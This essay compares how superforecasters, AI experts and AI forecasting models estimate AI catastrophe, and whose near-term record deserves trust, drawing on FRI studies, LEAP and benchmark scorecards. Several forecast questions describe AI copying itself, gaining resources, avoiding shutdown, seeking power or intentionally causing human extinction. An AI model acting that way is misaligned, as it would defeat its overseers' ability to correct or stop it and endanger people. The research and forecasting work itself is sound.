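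Forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but has since changed his mind. He argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) that a program can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so it can look up base rates where a person has to rely on judgement. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters. This advantage is much less useful for human extinction, which has no base rate.

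AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress, the subject that matters most here. Alexander reports that both the best human forecasters and the best AI ones keep underestimating it. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one.

### What the models say about catastrophe

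The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026. Four leading AI models forecast each disaster, and FRI reports their median. The table compares AIRO's first published figures for an AI catastrophe with those from the XPT, which defined a catastrophe in nearly the same way.

| AI catastrophe | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI models, 2026 |
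|---|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.47% |
| by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6% |
| by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 12.3% |

The models' figures are also well above those of FRI's current expert panel, which gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. (FRI updates the dashboard weekly, which may be why Harford reported a figure of under 5% for 2050.)

These models put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 nearly six times as high as superforecasters do, which is a problem for anyone who trusts superforecasters purely because of their scores. But the argument has a gap, because the programs that matched superforecasters were mostly specialised systems, while AIRO uses general-purpose models with a web search tool. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised ones. Neither kind has a track record of forecasting events decades away.

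A more serious problem is that the models may be repeating what people have written. Their figures are very close to those of the XPT's AI experts at all three dates. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the models gave 19%, also close to the XPT experts' 20% and far from the superforecasters' 9%. The match could be a coincidence, but the XPT's results have been online since 2023, so the models could have absorbed them in training, and they can also look them up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and lists the main sources behind its forecast.

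Models sometimes rely heavily on human forecasts. Good Judgment points to an earlier FRI finding that when GPT-4.5 could see prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them. That is sensible on ordinary questions, because market prices are usually accurate. On AI catastrophe, the published numbers are the opinions in dispute, so a model that copies them adds no new evidence. People who worry about AI have probably written far more about its dangers than people who don't, so even a model that weighs everything it reads may give estimates closer to those of the worried group.

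The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so they weren't all copying one number. They could also have found the expert panel's lower figures, yet their median was still higher. But all four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and learned from much of the same text, so they probably share many errors and count as fewer than four independent forecasters.

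FRI could test for copying by turning off the models' web search, or by giving them altered documents in which the XPT's experts said 1% instead of 12%. If the forecasts followed the altered figure, readers would know to treat them mainly as a summary of human opinion. Neither test would remove what the models learned in training. Avoiding that influence would require training a capable model on text that doesn't discuss AI risk.

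## Choosing near-term questions that could show who is right

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to act on it, so researchers have looked for proxy questions, which can be answered within a few years and have some connection to the long-term outcome.

A near-term question can help a layperson in two ways, though some questions help in only one. A question can test the forecasters, because the group that gave a higher probability to what happened has earned some trust. Its answer can also be evidence about the danger, which should change a person's risk estimate no matter who predicted it.

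Three questions from a 2023 FRI project show the difference. The table gives medians from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) for 11 participants worried about AI and 11 sceptics. "Risk" means the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (worried / sceptics) | What a yes says about the forecasters | Worried group's risk after yes / no | Sceptics' risk after yes / no |
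|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% / 10% | 8 to 1 for the worried group | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Most people who have studied alignment agree on a theoretical solution | 5% / 5% | nothing | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25 to 1 for the worried group | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |

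A testing law would be a good way to compare the two groups' forecasting, since one group expected it and the other didn't, but it wouldn't change either group's median risk estimate. An agreed solution to alignment would greatly reassure the worried group, but it couldn't show who forecasts better because both groups thought it equally unlikely.

These questions have the same weakness as other short-run records when they are used to test forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute itself leaves open whether a group that is right about AI in 2030 should be trusted about 2100. News about the danger avoids that problem, but people can plan around such news only if they know in advance how they would react to it.

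### What an answer should do to an estimate

Probability theory limits how people can expect to react. Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates a person would hold after each answer, weighted by the chance of each answer:

risk now = P(yes) × risk after yes + P(no) × risk after no

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to about 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

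If the average came out higher than 20%, Alice would already be expecting future evidence to make her more worried, and she should raise her estimate today. One of the sceptics noticed this during the project. This person saw perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and realised that the forecast might therefore be too low. They multiplied it by ten. (It was still tiny.)

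The same rule explains why sceptics can't expect to learn much from any one question. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an answer that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%.

The value of information of a question is how far its answer would move a person's estimate on average, counting each answer in proportion to its probability. FRI measures a move from an old estimate q to a new estimate p as

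D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and defines the value of information as P(yes) × D after yes + P(no) × D after no. The highest possible value belongs to a question that would settle the matter completely, as a perfect crystal ball would. FRI reports each question's value as a share of that maximum, which makes it possible to compare people who start from very different estimates. Alice's question is worth about 2% of a crystal ball.

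### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

FRI ran the project in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several of them also had strong public forecasting records, so the project wasn't simply a comparison between forecasting skill and knowledge of AI.

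The question they disagreed on was slightly broader than extinction. It also covered a collapse in which the human population stays below one million, or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics read material on AI risk beforehand, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists, including one from Google's AI lab DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change one or both of their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Karger's later figure of 50 to 100 hours fits the sceptics better than the worried participants.

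The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. FRI's abstract gives only the final figures. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because officials and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4's release that spring. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

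### The best cruxes they found

Participants and staff suggested about 250 cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 37 questions, and people spent about ten minutes on each of 33 and about an hour on the other four. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each answer could be expected to narrow or widen the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. The table's value columns give the median share of a crystal ball's value.

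| Event by 2030 | Value to the worried group | Value to the sceptics | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% narrower |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% narrower |
| The computing needed for a leading AI result falls a hundredfold within a month | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.43% narrower |
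| The XPT superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% narrower |
| The US adopts at least four of Muehlhauser's twelve AI policy ideas | 0.40% | 0.01% | 7.10% wider |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | 10.33% wider |

The best question for bringing the groups together was about METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Answering it would close only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical pair with one person from each group, or roughly one percentage point out of 22.7.

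Most of that narrowing would come from the worried participants becoming a little less worried if evaluators haven't found these abilities by the end of 2030. If evaluators do find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but many of the worried participants would also become more worried. In the typical pair, the sceptic would go from 0.20% to 0.22% and the worried participant from 22.9% to 30.5%, leaving them further apart.

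The expected narrowing is so small because of the averaging rule. If two people agree on the chance of a yes, each person's average future estimate equals their present one, so the average difference between them can't shrink. In the typical pair, the worried participant put the chance of a yes at 31.5% and the sceptic put it at 15%. FRI used a compromise of about 22%. The gap narrows by a point only because this compromise is lower than the worried participant's figure.

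Each side's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would cut its median estimate to 6% if three of the five alignment researchers halved theirs. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all, and one explained that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Participants probably meant that if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their minds by 2030, something convincing must have happened, not that they would simply copy their allies. But such cruxes are nearly useless to a layperson, who would first have to decide whose change of mind counts.

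Fast growth in the US economy, apps written entirely by AI and a partisan split over AI are popular topics, but none of them would change the median participant's estimate in either group.

All these results are fragile. With only 11 people on each side, chance could have produced much of the ranking. More time to think could also reverse an answer. One question was about two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. The worried group's median estimate of the risk given such disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after an hour, which was lower than its estimate for a future without them. Participants also misjudged their own reactions. Worried participants expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the project because policymakers had started to pay attention.

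### What still divided them

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what happens afterwards. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption of AI. The worried group thought AI could speed up its own development and act in the world through computers or hired humans.

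The two groups disagreed most about AI's goals. The worried group's median probability that powerful AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was about 0.02%. Their medians for people deliberately using AI to cause extinction were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals but saw no good reason to think this likely. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap, because the worried group also gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the sceptics gave 1%.

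These disputes came from different habits of reasoning. The sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while many of the worried participants thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. Each framing makes a different outcome look improbable, and no event due by 2030 shows which framing to start from. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. That preference is a reason to choose proxy questions about observed behaviour, since both sides would count the answers as evidence.

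### Asking experts what would change their minds

A second FRI study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tried to find better questions through hour-long individual interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person named reasonably likely events that would change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then described what they would expect to follow. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and gives a new probability of extinction at the end of every branch.

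The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. After a first round of filtering, eight sceptical superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration and 11 worried experts rated the most promising. The superforecasters' average estimate of the risk was 0.25%, and the experts' was about 17%. For some high-scoring questions, the table gives the average value as a share of a crystal ball's value, followed by the factor by which a "yes" answer would multiply the risk.

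| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.55%, ×13 | 1.26%, ×1.9 |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response does little good | 6.34%, ×23 | not asked |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 1.59%, ×2.4 | 3.00%, ×1.4 |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high while alignment remains very hard and politically neglected | 0.54%, ×1.3 | 10.19%, ×4.2 |
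| By 2070, no AGI exists that passes tests of alignment | 0.37%, ×0.8 | 14.71%, ×1.5 |

For 2030, both groups gave the top score to a question about AI systems cutting people off from voting, travel or money. For later dates, the superforecasters' best question was about mass deaths, and the experts' was about alignment. The same answer to the alignment question would move the groups in opposite directions. The experts apparently took the absence of an aligned AGI to mean that any AGI would be unaligned, while the superforecasters may have taken it to mean that nobody had built AGI. A better question would distinguish between unaligned AGI and no AGI.

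The averages also exaggerate how much the superforecasters agreed. One of them thought there was only a 0.5% chance that AI would cut people off in this way by 2030, but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. On average, the other seven would not have changed their estimates. None of the differences between questions was statistically significant.

The interviews seem to be a better source of questions than popularity. By the superforecasters' ratings, the study's questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus.

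Combining several questions produced a much larger range of estimates than any single crux did. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of four events: the first three in the table and a finding by experts that extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible at fairly low cost. If all four happened, their average estimate would rise about elevenfold, from 0.94% to roughly 10%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%. However, one person's estimate of 4.2% accounts for most of the 0.94% average.

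That starting figure was higher than the same group's earlier average. Between July 2023 and early 2024, one superforecaster raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events during those months, or thinking through the scenarios, may have changed the two forecasters' minds.

### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

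The XPT's closing survey included questions on a simpler proxy, the arrival of advanced AI. These covered AGI and "transformative AI", defined as growth of more than 15% in the world economy within a year. Hadshar reports the median probabilities of human extinction.

| Assumption and date | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
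| Transformative AI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% |

A layperson can use these figures to defer to the superforecasters about danger but not about timing. One person who held both of their first two estimates could give AGI by 2070 a chance of at most 22.5%, because 22.5% of 1% is the full 0.225%. (Medians needn't obey this rule exactly.) A reader who now considers AGI by 2070 almost certain should therefore take 1%, not 0.38%, as the superforecasters' view. Even 1% may be too low if AGI comes early, since participants may have pictured it arriving close to 2070, with only a few decades left for anything to go wrong.

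The experts were less worried about fast economic growth than about AGI. Of the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe by 2100 more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had kept powerful AI under control. Economists will be able to measure the growth, but on its own it won't show whether the risk has risen or fallen.

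### Which cruxes have been settled?

One crux from the adversarial collaboration may already have been met. It was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from either Hilbert's problems or the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Under FRI's rules, a panel ultimately decides whether the AI supplied the key pieces.

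If the panel says yes, that will be some evidence that the sceptics forecast AI better, because they gave the event a 20% chance and the worried group gave it 10%. With that likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, a reader who thought either group equally likely to be the better forecaster would move from 50% to 67% in favour of the sceptics. This shift is modest and based on ten-minute forecasts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad result favoured the XPT's experts by more.

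By the participants' own account, a yes on the question about an AI breakthrough in mathematics would hardly change their estimates of the danger. They said it would leave the worried group's median at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%, where both stood at the end of the project. After a no, the medians would be about 24% and 0.10%. Such a breakthrough would therefore not settle the argument, though a layperson might expect it to.

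Another crux, whether AI will forecast more accurately in 2030 than a team of ten superforecasters, may be close to being settled. The worried group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics gave it 19%. The best bots are already nearly as accurate as Metaculus's professional forecasters. If AI does beat the team, the result would favour the worried group as forecasters by 1.7 to 1, and the median estimate of the risk would be 26% in the worried group and 0.20% among the sceptics.

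Almost all the other cruxes run until 2030. Although a question can resolve yes earlier, it can't resolve no until its deadline, and the question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown would narrow the gap mainly by resolving no. McCaslin and colleagues want researchers to check, as the questions resolve, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

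## How both groups have done on questions already answered

Earlier studies almost never tested superforecasters and specialists on the same questions, but the XPT did. Its participants forecast near-term results as well as distant dangers, and by mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (apparently counting each date as a separate question) had known answers. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. In an analysis released in September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported "overall performance parity" between the two groups.

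### A tie overall

FRI found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Experts scored almost the same as superforecasters even on questions in their own field.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, or at about the 3rd percentile. A layperson would have done well to defer to either group on questions like these, and the choice between them would have made little difference.

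Individual participants failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or a continuing trend, but their combined forecasts did better. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile. It found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat trend extrapolation. The XPT's estimates of 0.38% and 3% are also medians, so the medians' record is more relevant here than that of individuals, though it is modest. Human extinction also has no past trend to extrapolate.

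The overall tie also depends on the mix of questions. Experts were further off on hydrogen and carbon capture, while superforecasters were further off on AI. A tournament with more questions about AI benchmarks and fewer about clean energy would probably have favoured the experts. The AI questions should count for more when deciding whom to trust about AI, even though there were few of them.

### Four questions about AI

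Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

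| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Neither group thought any of these results more likely than not, but the experts were less surprised every time.

The ratios for the four results can't simply be multiplied together, because the results aren't independent. The same improvements in language models raised scores on all these tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models' scores on a different set of five tests were also correlated, perhaps because one underlying ability affects them all. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and a reader who began at even odds on which group understood AI progress better would become 98.5% confident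 that the experts did.

In the extreme case, each group effectively made only one forecast, about whether AI would improve quickly. Suppose the experts gave this a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%, and that quick improvement was certain to produce all four results. The likelihood ratio would then be 2.5, and a hundred more tests wouldn't change it.

The geometric mean of the ratios in the table is 2.8, which would move an undecided reader from 50% to 74%. If the four results counted as two independent ones, the ratio would be about 8 and the reader would reach 89%. The right answer is probably nearer to 74% than to the 98.5% that four independent results would give, because two of the four questions were about competition mathematics and all four depended on the same kind of model. This is moderately good evidence that the XPT's experts had a better grasp of how fast AI would improve.

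### Superforecasters have since caught up

By the time LEAP began in 2025, both groups had seen several years of rapid AI progress, and its superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than its experts did.

One question was about METR's time horizon, the length of software task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About four fifths of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected by December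 had happened within three weeks of the survey opening.

Both groups were too slow by about the same amount, so the result gives no reason to prefer either. On some longer-range questions, superforecasters now expect more from AI than experts do:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 |
| Year most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists, if they do by 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |
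| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040 | 45% | 25% |

The drug forecasts come from an earlier survey, in autumn 2025. Superforecasters also predicted that AI would beat them at forecasting in 2028, while the experts said 2030. The superforecasters' answer again looks closer, since by July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged that the best systems were probably as good as superforecasters.

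Over nine months, LEAP's superforecasters also raised their rating of AI's importance by more than the experts did. FRI asked both groups to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap.

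Superforecasters as a group seem to have abandoned the expectations about AI progress they held in 2022, as one would hope of people selected partly for revising their forecasts. This weakens the case for ignoring them on AI because of what they believed then, but also the case for relying on their 0.38% estimate, which comes from the 2022 tournament and reflects those earlier expectations.

### Todd's scorecard

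*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and takes part in LEAP, and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That view might have inclined Todd to notice fast progress, but the comparison also includes forecasts Todd got wrong.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
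|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
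| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

On the first two tests, Todd had predicted higher scores than most LEAP panellists, so most of them were even further off. Annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate, was higher than in even the fast-moving *AI 2027* scenario, although Todd reports that events overall have moved at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

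Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The corrections probably made higher scores possible, since a model can't score 94% if many of the official answers are wrong. However, the 40% score at the end of 2025 came before the update and was already above Todd's forecast for a year later.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things that leaders said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months. This order fits the XPT's benchmark questions, but not LEAP's METR question, where the superforecasters' median was slightly above the experts'. The scorecard is much stronger evidence that nearly everyone underestimated progress than that experts still forecast better than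 superforecasters.

### Do worried people exaggerate AI progress?

If people who fear AI tend to exaggerate everything about it, their forecasts of AI progress should be too high. One test of this is a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, which asked 421 people early in 2025 to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI reports the results.

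| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
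| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These worried forecasters overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, and they expected barely half the revenue the companies reached. Part of the revenue miss came from an outdated starting value, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. But even measured from the correct starting value, revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents had based their forecasts on it doubling or tripling.

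People could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Their ranges were reasonable for the benchmarks, where between 70% and 87% contained the answer, depending on the benchmark, but only 58% did for revenue.

They overestimated public concern the most, expecting it to be about three times as high as it turned out to be. In the XPT, the people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were. Worried people seem to predict AI systems better than they predict other people's reactions to them, and the probability of extinction depends on both.

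Some questions concerned dangerous capabilities more directly than test scores do. OpenAI rated how far its models could help someone cause various kinds of harm, and survey respondents forecast whether those ratings would rise. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a rise for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give much practical help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts both badly underestimated this kind of help. The ratings are OpenAI's judgments of what its models could help people do, and a rise doesn't mean that anyone carried out an attack.

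The survey can't show that people worried about AI forecast better than superforecasters, because superforecasters didn't take it as a group and its one-year forecasts are easier than the XPT's three-year ones. It does give some evidence about individuals. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third of the 421, and Peter Wildeford, whose record had seemed less well documented than Samotsvety's, came 14th.

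In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, though a difference that size would often arise by chance. Epoch AI notes that some people expect human-level AI late because they think benchmarks measure progress towards it badly, not because they expect scores to rise slowly, which is one reason the two groups could be equally accurate.

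### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, experts surveyed for LEAP forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Little more than a year later, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd, writing in October 2026, reports that AI also seems to have solved another in September, though mathematicians had not yet formally validated that result.

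The superforecasters' and the public's forecasts were close to the experts', so the result counts against all three groups about equally (the likelihood ratio between them is about 1). A single surprise at 10% wouldn't be remarkable, but this was one of a series of misses, nearly all of them underestimates of progress.

People who gave low probabilities often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The panel's medians for 2027 and 2030 are almost identical to these figures. The panellists may not have done this calculation, but their short-range forecasts for AI were no higher than the historical rate for mathematicians would suggest. That rate was a poor guide because the way people do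 mathematics was about to change.

Others argued that current AI could apply known techniques but couldn't produce the new concepts such a problem demands. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Many panellists who gave high probabilities cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, perhaps within a year and a half. Even people with expertise in mathematics underestimated AI, and the company's optimism about its own technology was more accurate than such optimism usually is.

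The experts disagreed with each other much more than they differed as a group from the superforecasters, and choosing one group over the other would have made almost no difference. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less, so the first quarter gave at least five times as high a probability to what then happened.

The panellists may have been less pessimistic about the mathematics than their median forecasts suggest, because some may have been forecasting when the prize would be awarded. The institute cannot award a prize until at least two years after a solution is published, and many panellists said this made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. The November 2026 proof could not receive the prize before late 2028.

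Other groups did worse. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving such a mathematical problem was about 2054. Todd himself expected fast progress in general but gave only a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. In FRI's 2023 collaboration, the sceptics of AI risk gave a similar breakthrough twice the probability that the worried group did.

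### Where slower expectations were right

AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Todd and most other forecasters expected this. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on "pretty much as normal for a while".

Some predictions of rapid change have failed. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, a September 2025 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. The prediction failed partly because the models weren't good enough, and partly because organisations take time to change how they work.

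Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed that AI is becoming more impressive as fast as people who think AGI is near expect, but more useful only as fast as people who think it is far off expect. The economic statistics fit this, but AI companies' revenue doesn't, since it grew faster than almost anyone predicted.

The lack of large economic effects from AI so far doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk is better, because hardly anyone expected large effects this early. If AI helps with 5.7% of work and saves a fifth of the time on it, it frees only about 1% of all working time. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% could both have predicted that GDP would look normal in 2026. Slow adoption does make one of the superforecasters' written reasons for their low estimate more plausible, namely that nobody would put AI in charge of critical systems.

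### From test scores to extinction

The experts' better record on the XPT's AI questions favours their 3% only if the group that forecast AI progress better is also likely to be better at forecasting extinction. Let t be the probability that the same group is better at both, rather than the two skills being unrelated. A reader who started undecided should then have this much confidence in the experts on extinction:

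t × (confidence in the experts on AI progress) + (1 − t) × 50%

The table applies this to the two ways of counting the four results.

| t | Results count as one (74%) | Results fully independent (98.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 62% | 74% |
| 25% | 56% | 62% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

Unless t is high, it hardly matters whether the likelihood ratio is 3 or 65.

A high t would make sense if superforecasters gave low forecasts for both test scores and extinction because they generally expect little to change. Some superforecasters in the XPT did suspect that recent AI progress was hype. If a general expectation of little change lowered both forecasts, their misses on MATH and MMLU would be a reason to suspect that their 0.38% for extinction is also too low.

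However, most of the disagreement about extinction seems to be about how dangerous powerful AI would be, rather than how fast AI will progress. Even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, against the experts' 6%. Correcting the superforecasters' expectations about progress would therefore raise their estimate only from 0.38% to about 1%. No benchmark score has tested either group's view of the danger.

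Among individual participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. This suggests that t is low, but less strongly than it seems to. Most of the questions weren't about AI. Each person also answered only some of them, so luck strongly affected individual scores, which makes any real correlation look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates would show up as 0.2.

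No one has measured t, but about a quarter seems reasonable. At that value, the experts' success in forecasting AI progress would raise an undecided reader's confidence in their extinction forecasts from 50% to about 60% at most. This is a real advantage, but far smaller than the benchmark results first suggest.

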